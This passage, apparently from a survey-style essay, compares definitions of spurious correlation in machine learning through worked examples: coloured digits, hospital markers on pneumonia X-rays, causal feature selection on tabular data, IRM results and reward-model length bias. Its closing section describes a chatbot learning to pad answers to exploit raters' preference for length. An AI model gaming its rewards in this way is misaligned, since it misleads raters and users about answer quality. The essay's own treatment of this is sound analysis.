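| Yes | No | 3.75% | 7.5% | 33.75% |
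| No | Yes | 11.25% | 10% | 1.25% |
| No | No | 1.25% | 2.5% | 11.25% |

Balanced labels make the numbers match, but the argument also holds without them. As long as shape and label have the same joint distribution in every environment, Bayes' rule lets us produce that distribution by drawing either the shape or the label first.

Under both graphs, a digit of shape 1 therefore has label 1 with probability 75% in all three environments, so shape passes the stability test. But if only parents of the label are legitimate, shape is legitimate under the first graph and spurious under the second, and no analysis of these data can determine which graph is correct.

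An experiment on the shape could distinguish the two graphs. If someone sets the shape to 1 before the label exists, 75% of the labels will be 1 under the first graph and 50% under the second, so a hundred trials would usually be enough. Repainting the digits wouldn't help, because colour doesn't affect the label under either graph.

A new environment could replace the experiment if only one mechanism had changed there. For example, if the two shapes were no longer equally common but each still had its usual label 75% of the time, the shape would have to be the cause of the label.

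A defender of the stability definition could say that three environments are too few. Arjovsky and colleagues require stability across all valid interventions, and one of these assigns the shapes at random. Under the second graph, shape would then carry no information about the label, so it would be unstable and the two definitions would agree. But predicting the result of that intervention requires knowing the graph.

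Data from several environments can sometimes reveal how a nuisance such as colour relates to the label. Kaur and colleagues give a test for this that assumes, among other things, that the core features don't vary with the environment and that the data record every nuisance:

- If the label is independent of the environment once the colour is known, the correlation comes from selection.
- If it isn't, but the image is independent of the environment once colour and label are known, the label causes the colour.
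- Otherwise, colour and label share a common cause.

For the coloured digits, the test correctly finds that the label causes the colour. But it assumes that the shape causes the label, and the two graphs differ on whether it does.

### Eight cases and five definitions

In the next table, the causal definition means that a feature is spurious unless it is a parent of the label. Under the counterfactual definition, a feature is spurious if changing it alone would never change the correct label. Every definition except the stability definition also requires the feature to correlate with the label in the pooled data. The core feature is shape in the digits example and the moon's phase in the moonlight example.

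| Feature and label | Causal | Stability | Single-feature | Conditional independence | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, for a digit's label | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Not | Spurious |
| Shape, if it causes the label | Not | Not | Spurious | Not | Not |
| Shape, if the label causes it | Spurious | Not | Spurious | Not | Spurious |
| Tide height, for moonlight | Spurious | Not | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
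| Fever, for influenza | Spurious | Depends | Spurious | Depends | Spurious |
| "Not", for contradiction | Depends | Depends | Spurious | Not | Not |
| One of two switches, for a lamp | Not | Spurious | Spurious | Not | Not |
| A feature whose correlation cancels | Not | Spurious | Not | Not | Not |

At least two of the definitions disagree in every row. Even the standard example, the colour of the digits, is not spurious under conditional independence, because colour helps to show whether noise flipped the label. If the colour were copied from the shape instead of the label, with errors in 10%, 20% and 90% of the digits in the three environments, it would be spurious under all five definitions.

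The tide is a stable feature only across ordinary nights, when the Sun keeps shining. Whether fever counts as stable depends on whether the data cover more than one season. Under the conditional-independence definition, the classification of fever depends on which features are treated as core. Fever would be redundant given a perfect laboratory test, but not given the knowledge that the patient had met an infected person.

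Whether the correlation between the word "not" and the label is spurious depends on the definition. Under the causal definition, it depends on whether the label or the sentence came first. In MNLI the label came first, so it caused the word, but when a reader labels a finished sentence, the word causes the label. The counterfactual definition uses the reader's label, because an edited sentence has to be labeled again. Under the stability definition, the answer depends on whether writers in different environments use negation differently.

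The single switch is a real cause, but its effect depends on a hidden second switch, so it is spurious only under the stability and single-feature definitions. When a feature's correlation cancels out in the pooled data, the problem can be detected only with the stability definition.

### Pneumonia and the metal marker

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

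| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of the patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, used another 10% to tune it and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on all the Indiana images, which were not used for training or tuning. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They also calculated accuracy, after setting the threshold for each test so that the model detected 95% of the pneumonia cases.

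| Test images | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 73.2% |
| NIH alone | 0.733 | 24.3% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 | 63.0% |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 23.8% |

The model's AUC was higher for the two training hospitals together than for either one alone. Many comparisons in the combined test pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank these pairs correctly.

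About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Among pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks 73% correctly and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which made no use of the X-ray itself, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

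The model's AUC in Indiana was slightly higher than at either training hospital alone, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean that it was worse at detecting pneumonia from the lungs there. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the networks used the hospital. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in each group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

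| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks scored better at the training hospitals when the hospital was more informative, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Scores there fell, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for harm is weaker.

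Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, separate from their pneumonia model, and found the metal marker by examining that network. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, and the marker was one of its strongest clues. The evidence that the pneumonia model used the marker is therefore less direct than the usual account suggests. Bell and Wang, for example, describe the pneumonia model as having learned to detect the marker.

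But the marker wasn't necessary to identify the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to do so with at least 95% confidence. The pneumonia model may have used the hospital cues in any of these regions.

### Is the marker spurious?

The marker is spurious under the causal and counterfactual definitions, because moving it would not change whether a patient has pneumonia. If the marker identifies the hospital, the whole difference of 33 percentage points between NIH and Mount Sinai is also spurious by Plecko and Bareinboim's measure.

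It is less clear whether the hospital itself counts as a spurious feature. Zech and colleagues labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the labels from the other two sources were stricter. The same lungs could therefore receive different labels at different hospitals, so the hospital is a cause of the recorded label, though not of the disease.

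Whether the marker is spurious under the conditional-independence definition also depends on how the hospitals labelled the lungs. Suppose the core features are everything visible in the lungs. If every hospital had labelled the same lungs in the same way, the marker would add no information about the label beyond those features, so it would be spurious. Because the hospitals' labelling actually differed, the marker does add information and is not spurious. Even with consistent labels, the marker could help a model that reads lungs imperfectly.

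Under the single-feature definition, the marker is spurious in the original data, but not in the group where the pneumonia rate is 5% at both hospitals, because there it carries no information about the label. It is also not spurious within a single hospital that always uses the same marker.

Whether the marker counts as stable depends on which environments are compared. If they are NIH and Mount Sinai, and the two use different markers, it is stable by this definition because no marker occurs in both. Adding Indiana might not change this. The networks' internal features separated Mount Sinai's images from those of NIH and Indiana, which had almost the same pneumonia rate, so a rule that predicts a low risk unless the image looks like Mount Sinai's would be nearly stable across all three. But if the environments are the five artificial groups, the marker is clearly unstable, because the pneumonia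 rate among images with the Mount Sinai marker ranges from 0.1% to 9.9%.

Testing whether the pneumonia model is counterfactually invariant to the marker means swapping the markers and checking whether its predictions change. Zech and colleagues didn't report such a test. A model that passed it could still identify the hospital from the rest of the image. Kaur and colleagues give the hospital as an example of a spurious attribute, which covers the marker and every other trace of the hospital in the image. But testing for invariance to the hospital would require X-rays of the same patient from different hospitals.

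### Which definitions imply which?

For each pair of definitions, the table shows whether a feature that is spurious under the one on the left must also be spurious under the one at the top. If not, it gives a counterexample.

| | Causal | Stability | Single-feature | Conditional independence | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | – | Tide and moonlight | Yes | Colour of the digits | Old maids and clover |
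| **Stability** | Lamp switch | – | Cancelling feature | Colour of the digits | Lamp switch |
| **Single-feature** | Shape as a cause | Shape as a cause | – | Colour of the digits | Shape as a cause |
| **Conditional independence** | A cause with an exact copy among the core features | Tide and moonlight | Yes | – | Gas knob, with the flame as core feature |
| **Counterfactual** | Yes | Tide and moonlight | Yes | Colour of the digits | – |

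Three of the four implications hold because these definitions require a correlation with the label. The fourth follows from Fawkes and Evans's result that if changing one variable never changes another, the causal graph has no arrow from the first to the second.

Several of the missing implications hold under extra assumptions:

- **Causal and stability.** Peters and colleagues prove that the full set of parents is stable if nobody intervenes on the label. This doesn't extend to indirect causes. In a county where mice leave the bees alone, the number of old maids would no longer predict the clover crop, even though bees pollinate clover as before. In the other direction, Arjovsky and colleagues claim that a rule that is stable across all valid interventions uses only the parents.
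- **Causal and counterfactual.** If a feature is neither a direct nor an indirect cause of the label, changing it never changes the label. The two definitions therefore differ only on indirect causes.
- **Causal and conditional independence.** If the core features are all the parents of the label, a feature adds nothing to them unless the label affects it, directly or indirectly. This assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection. The colour of the digits is an exception because it is an effect of the label.
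- **Stability and single-feature.** If the label has the same average everywhere, an unstable feature must be informative in at least one environment. Without this condition, even a coin toss recorded on each X-ray is unstable, because heads would go with a pneumonia rate of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH.

If someone sets a feature at random, any correlation with the label that isn't due to chance means the feature affects the label in at least some cases. Such a correlation isn't spurious under the counterfactual definition. But a feature can affect the label without being correlated with it, as the lamp with two randomly set switches shows.

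Eisenstein would combine the two perspectives and concentrate on words that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it.

### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts arise because the definitions apply to different things. The stability definition applies to sets of features, such as the pair of lamp switches, the single-feature definition to one feature at a time, and the definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* to a model's output. So the hospital marker can be spurious even if a particular model doesn't use it.

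Other conflicts depend on which distributions each definition considers. This explains most of the disagreement about tides, fever and the feature whose correlation cancels. It also explains why the definitions disagree about shape when the label causes it. Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions that assign shapes at random, which would make shape useless for prediction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* keeps the causal relationships and label proportions fixed and lets only the non-causal association between the label and the nuisance vary, so shape remains a reliable predictor.

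Zech and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This might work at every hospital, but it would fail for newly arrived emergency patients who have no tube yet. The correlation is stable across hospitals but not across stages of treatment, so someone has to decide which of these differences the model must handle.

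The remaining disagreements are about what stays fixed when a feature changes. Changing the number of old maids affects the clover if the numbers of cats, mice and bees can change in response, but not if the number of bees stays the same. Similarly, moving a marker on an X-ray changes less than sending the patient to another hospital, which may also change the machine and how the image is processed.

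Definitions can also disagree because some compare individual cases and others compare proportions. If the upstairs switch is set at random, flipping the downstairs switch changes whether the lamp is lit in each case, but not the proportion of cases in which it is lit. Fawkes and Evans show that equal proportions would guarantee invariance in each case if they also held among cases with the same actual outcome. The lamp doesn't meet this condition, because flipping the downstairs switch would turn it off in every case where it is now lit. Checking the condition in general requires knowing what would have happened in the same case if the feature had had a different value.

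## Which definition predicts failure on new data?

To guide a designer, a definition of spurious correlation should pick out features that harm a model when conditions change. The most direct test is to train the same kind of model with and without those features and compare the results in a new environment. Comparing IRM with ordinary training on the same features is less direct, because IRM may fail to find stable features even where they exist.

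Researchers measure harm either by accuracy in the new environment or by how far accuracy falls from the old environment. These measures can disagree. For example, a model that ignores its input and always gives the more common answer may lose little accuracy only because its accuracy was already low in the old environment.

### Causal features in sixteen datasets

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the causal definition on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with interpretable columns such as age and education, so they could use published research to judge which features affect the label. They compared three sets of features:

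- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- Arguably causal features include these and any others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- The full set contains every feature in the table.

In the diabetes task, for example, sex and education count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anticausal, because diabetes makes it more likely. Of the 25 features, 4 are causal and 17 arguably causal.

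Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, selected the best ones using data from the training environments and tested them in a new one. Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in the old and new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell significantly less than the causal models' accuracy in 7 tasks. The causal models' accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they simply predicted the more common outcome.

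Five tasks included anticausal features. On their own, these features predicted the label no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

These results contradict the causal definition's prediction, though less strongly than a score of 16 to 0 suggests. In 7 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The choice of features hardly mattered in the diabetes task, where every set of features, and even a constant guess, scored about 87% to 88% in the training environments and 82% to 84% in the new one.

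Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. The only subsets significantly better than the full set were a few in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of these left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, even though that skill clearly affects the answer. Nastl and Hardt had no explanation for why removing a cause of the label helped.

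They suggest that the full set may do well because the environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If the probability of each label, given all the features, stays the same, the best rule in one environment is also the best in the others. The full set then passes the stability test, and removing features only discards information. If this explanation is right, the results count against the causal definition but not the stability definition.

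### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that the supposedly causal features often had an unstable relation to the label. They examined three of the tasks where the full set had the largest advantage. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the features whose relation to the label changed most between environments, although Nastl and Hardt had classed both as causal. Many non-causal features changed little or not at all.

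Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or the data lacked some common causes. Both are plausible, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably made some mistakes. But a true cause can also look unstable when another cause varies, as the lamp with two switches shows. If researchers may reclassify any cause that turns out to be unstable, the causal definition no longer makes its own prediction.

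The reply therefore defends causal theory by showing that the theory's assumptions did not hold in these data. A designer would still reach much the same practical conclusion as Nastl and Hardt, that a list of causes drawn up by experts was a poor guide to which features would remain useful.

### How large must the change be?

Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the benefits of causal features appear only after a large enough change. They illustrate this with artificial data in which

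Y = aX + sbR + noise,

where X is the causal feature, R stands for the non-causal features and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, a rule with all the features predicted better. When s changed to −1, the rule with X alone did.

In a simple case, R is a single feature, independent of X, with mean 0 and variance 1, and b and the noise variance are both 1. A rule fitted to plenty of training data then gives R a weight of 1. In the new environment, this rule has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², while a rule that leaves out R has an error of 1 + s².

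| Value of s in the new environment | Error with X and R | Error with X alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

R therefore remains useful until its relation to the label has lost half its strength. Under the stability definition, even a small change makes R's correlation spurious, so dropping R on that basis is a mistake when s is between 0.5 and 1. The example is less informative about causes, because if the equation is read as a causal mechanism, R is also a cause of Y and differs from X only in that its effect changes.

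*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about datasets for testing robustness. On many of these, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The coloured digits show the opposite pattern, because the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but far less accurate in the test.

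Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. One such condition, from the earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), is that the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that most of the datasets the team examined from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, showed accuracy on the line. Good results on those datasets therefore do not show that a model avoids spurious correlations.

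*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best methods designed for new environments, including IRM. If the unstable correlations in those datasets hardly changed between environments, removing them could not have helped much.

Salaudeen and colleagues define spurious correlations as unstable ones, and they recommend datasets where relying on such correlations reduces accuracy. These datasets are suitable for comparing algorithms, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how often unstable correlations reduce accuracy in practice, because the datasets were chosen for that effect. To test the definition itself, researchers would need environments chosen without regard to whether the correlations reverse. The natural interventions that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend, such as a pandemic, come closer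 to this.

Average accuracy on a dataset can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of similar examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. In an early version of the paper, they concluded that accuracy on the line "is often" a result of averaging over different kinds of examples, but they weakened this to "can be" in the published version.

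Two papers report better results on tabular data. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) chooses features that give a low average error and similar errors across environments, and it improved predictions in new environments. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features, without excluding every non-causal one. In three tests on data from another American state or a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance. In two of those tests, a competing method based on correlations did worse than the original features. These results compare algorithms and do not show that a model should use only causes.

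### Removing a redundant feature can hurt

Under the conditional-independence definition, a model that uses the core features correctly loses nothing by ignoring a spurious one. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2021) shows why ignoring the spurious feature may not help a model trained on limited data. In the paper's linear model, the core features determine the label exactly, and the spurious feature is also a weighted sum of the core features. The training examples are too few to determine all the weights, so many rules fit the data perfectly. Training selects the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights.

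For example, suppose the label is 2C₁ + 2C₂ and the spurious feature S is C₁ + C₂. The only training example has C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0, so S is 1 and the label is 2. Without S, training selects the rule 2C₁. With S, it selects C₁ + S, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2.

A new example with C₁ = 0 and C₂ = 1 also has label 2. The rule without S predicts 0, and the rule with S predicts 1. The training data don't show how C₂ affects the label, but S partly makes up for this because it depends on C₂ in the same direction as the label does.

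If S were C₁ − C₂ instead, the training example and both rules would be the same, but the rule with S would predict −1 for the new example, which is worse than 0. Removing S therefore helps in one case and hurts in the other, and we can't tell from the training data which case we are in. Removing S can also help one group of people and hurt another if the groups differ in which core features vary.

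Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even in a balanced dataset, where each of the feature's values occurs equally often with each label. They found similar effects in nonlinear models trained on toxic comments and photographs of celebrities. Their remedy is to label additional examples with the full model, then train a model without S on those labels. In the first case above, the second model could learn 2C₁ + C₂, which makes the same predictions as the full model.

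This shows that redundancy alone doesn't justify removing a feature. It is consistent with the definition, because S still adds nothing for someone who knows exactly how the label depends on the core features.

### Using colour in reverse

An unstable feature can also be useful if the model adjusts to each new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does this without labels from the new environment. The method predicts provisional labels from the stable features, uses them to estimate how the unstable features relate to the label in that environment, and then combines both kinds of feature.

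In the test environment of the coloured digits, provisional labels based on shape are right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the true label 10% of the time, so it agrees with the provisional label with probability

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%.

A model that knows the provisional labels are wrong 25% of the time can reverse this calculation:

(0.30 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 10%.

The model has now learned to treat red as evidence for label 0. It can be right 90% of the time by using colour in reverse, compared with 75% by using shape alone.

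The correction works only if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. Suppose the colour is instead a copy of the shape, and matches it only 30% of the time in the new environment. The calculation again gives 10% agreement between colour and label, but the true figure is 40%. A model that used colour in reverse would be right 60% of the time, 15 percentage points worse than using shape alone.

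Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method approaches the best possible predictor for the new environment as unlabelled data accumulates. Instability therefore predicts failure for a model with fixed rules, but not necessarily for one that can adjust. A hospital could use the method only after collecting a reasonable number of new X-rays, so it would not help with the first few patients.

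### Unstable shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests whether the cause of a spurious correlation affects how well IRM removes it. It uses shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, created as effects of the label, through a common cause or through selection. Each shortcut's correlation with the label differs in strength between two training environments and reverses in the test data. The table gives test accuracy first for ordinary training, then for IRM.

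| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points of accuracy where the shortcut still worked. The improvement supports the idea that instability matters regardless of the causal structure behind it. The study reversed the shortcuts to guarantee that they would mislead the model, so it cannot show how often this happens with natural text.

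IRM's success also depends on the setting. The study trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model from 2019. With coloured digits, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found that IRM did worse than ordinary training. The colour was unstable in that experiment too, so the result is evidence against IRM, not against the stability definition.

Another experiment used a natural association between gender and profession in short biographies. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender typical of their profession. The association was reversed in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM.

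Ordinary training was less accurate when the professions were similar (28.3% for the five most similar pairs, 58.4% for the five most different), probably because the rest of the biography then gave fewer clues. The stability definition classifies gender as spurious for every pair, so it doesn't predict this difference. The amount of harm also depends on how well the model can do without the feature.

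Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut can lower its accuracy on data where the shortcut is absent. In another experiment, the names of two actors indicated whether a film review was positive or negative. With a strong penalty, IRM raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading name, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews with no added name.

### How many correlated patterns does a model use?

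*UNMASK* selects patterns by the single-feature definition and then edits them out of texts to see which ones a trained model uses.

A language model proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs in MNLI. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172, and statistical tests and a ranking reduced these to 10. The list was capped at 10, so its length doesn't show how many patterns were correlated with a label. The number of selected patterns that pass the editing test is more useful.

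| Texts | Trained model | Patterns tested | Patterns the model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI sentence pairs | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 13 | 0 |

The share of patterns on which the two tests differ therefore ranges from none to all. It also depends on the model, since RoBERTa ignored three patterns that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data.

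Some of the gap may be due to sample size. The MNLI pattern with the strongest correlation has "always" or a similar word in one sentence and "never" or a similar word in the other. It failed the editing test for both models, even though removing it lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by an average of 7.4 percentage points, more than for two of the patterns that passed with BERT. The pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

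More basically, the editing test measures whether a model uses a pattern, not whether it should. In the online comments, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. *UNMASK* treats the sentiment words as legitimate but lists the insults among the spurious features. As with counterfactual invariance, someone must first decide which patterns should not matter.

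The patterns that passed did help reduce failures on new data. On HANS, the challenge set with misleading word overlap, the best method that used them raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

Whether the editing test improved on the correlations alone is less clear. For the online comments, a stricter version of the test edited one pattern at a time, and nine of the ten patterns passed with BERT. Retraining BERT's final layer on data balanced for all ten patterns raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 70.7%. Balancing for only those nine raised it to 71.8%, but results varied by about two percentage points between runs, and the two sets of patterns differed by only one.

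Film reviews would be a clearer comparison, because none of the correlated patterns in them passed the editing test. Balancing the data for these patterns hardly changed accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%. But the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so the experiment does not show which definition would have predicted failure under new conditions.

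## Does the answer depend on what the model is for?

*UNMASK* treats praise and insults differently, which reflects a judgement about how each classifier ought to work. Bell and Wang studied how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" and concluded that such judgements are typical, and that what makes a correlation spurious is "rarely a property of the data itself".

### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

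For the 2026 journal version of their paper, Bell and Wang searched a database of research for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random sample of 200, they kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. Both read these 65 papers independently, then compared notes and agreed on four reasons that researchers give, which they call pragmatic frames. They then looked for the same reasons in the 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, which brought the total to 287.

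| Frame | The model should use only correlations that... | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold for unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Causal definition | reflect a causal link | 12 (4%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper can give several reasons. These reasons are often looser than definitions. The search terms may have missed papers that discuss the same problem under the name of invariance, and causal definitions are more common in those papers.

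Under the relevance frame, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of an angler with a tench, a kind of fish. Its 1,000 labels include "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver", but not "angler" or "person". For a classifier choosing among these labels, only the fish is relevant. If the task were to write a caption, the angler would be at least as important.

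One example for generalizability is a classifier trained on photographs that has to recognize hand-drawn sketches of the same objects. Fur is a useful clue in a photograph but may be missing from a sketch, so whether fur is spurious depends on whether the model has to handle sketches. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which new data they have in mind.

Under the human-likeness frame, it is a fault for a network to recognize animals by skin texture, because people rely more on shape. Bell and Wang point out that human vision differs between cultures, and that developers often want medical systems to do better than doctors.

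The harmfulness frame can conflict with generalizability. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic, because these groups attract a lot of abuse. This correlation is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also block harmless comments in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Conversely, a correlation may be called spurious even if it does little harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of blond people are women. Researchers call gender a spurious clue to hair colour because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that this correlation does much harm.

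### Verdicts by stipulation

People who build a test for spurious correlations have to decide in advance which feature is spurious. Waterbirds, a popular test in which models distinguish water birds from land birds, treats the background as irrelevant. But a birdwatcher who sees a distant bird on a lake might use the lake to help identify it. A good score shows that a model can ignore the background, but it doesn't show that every bird classifier should ignore it.

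For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. This let them choose how to pair breeds with backgrounds. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in a training environment are in a jungle and 97% of the dachshunds are on a mountain, but in the test every bulldog is on a mountain.

Their definition depends on the classifier as well as on the pictures. If a background often occurs with a breed but neither causes the other, they call it a correlated, non-causal feature. They call it spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the breed, so the jungle can be spurious for one network but not for another trained on the same pictures. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the prediction without any dog in the picture. Their test doesn't check this directly, because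 they kept only pictures in which a captioning program had detected a dog.

A survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, gives a formal definition that, taken literally, contradicts itself. It calls a spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label, but defines a spurious correlation as the association between that attribute and the label. Grass, for example, does predict the label in a training set where most of the cows and few of the camels stand on it. The definition makes sense if "non-predictive" refers to data other than the training set, or if it means that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. The survey mentions both ideas in its informal explanations but not in the formal definition.

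Researchers who study the inside of a network may use "spurious" in nearly the opposite way. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if a network represents it internally but the representation does not influence the output. The researchers coloured small pictures of clothes and varied how closely the colour matched the label. They count colour as spurious when it is random, but not when it is fully correlated with the label.

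This usage suits the purpose of Walker and colleagues, who wanted a method that would distinguish what a network uses from what can merely be recovered from its internal activity. A simple classifier could recover the colours from that activity even when they were random. But Lynch and colleagues can call a colour spurious because a network uses it, while Walker and colleagues can call the same colour spurious because a network doesn't.

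### The length of an answer

The length of a chatbot's answer is a harder case, because it can influence the label directly. The reward models that developers use to train chatbots learn to predict people's choices between two answers to the same question. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Length seems to affect how people judge an answer. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimates that people correctly reject 54% of medium-length wrong answers, but only 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones.

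AI judges also tend to favour long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models judging medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in one dataset and 1.66 to 3.00 places better in another. The study compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, but the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

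Suppose that raters prefer longer answers in every setting. Length is then a cause of the label and has a stable relation to it. It also helps predict a rater's choice even when we know which answer is better, and changing the length alone can change the choice. Of the five definitions, only the single-feature definition would count length as spurious. Yet researchers commonly call it a spurious feature or a bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, describes length bias as a tendency to give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are.

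Researchers want the reward model to measure quality, and they use the rater's choice only as evidence of it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* makes this explicit with a causal graph that has separate variables for the true reward and the recorded choice, and an arrow from length directly to the choice. A footnote adds that "true" refers to what the user believes to be true.

For example, suppose every pair consists of a better and a worse answer. Raters choose the better one 85% of the time if it is longer, but only 40% of the time if it is shorter. In the training data, the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The chatbot then learns to pad its answers, and the share of pairs in which the better answer is longer drops to 30%, although the raters behave as before.

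| Rule | Predicts the vote: training | Predicts the vote: after padding | Finds the better answer: training | Finds the better answer: after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
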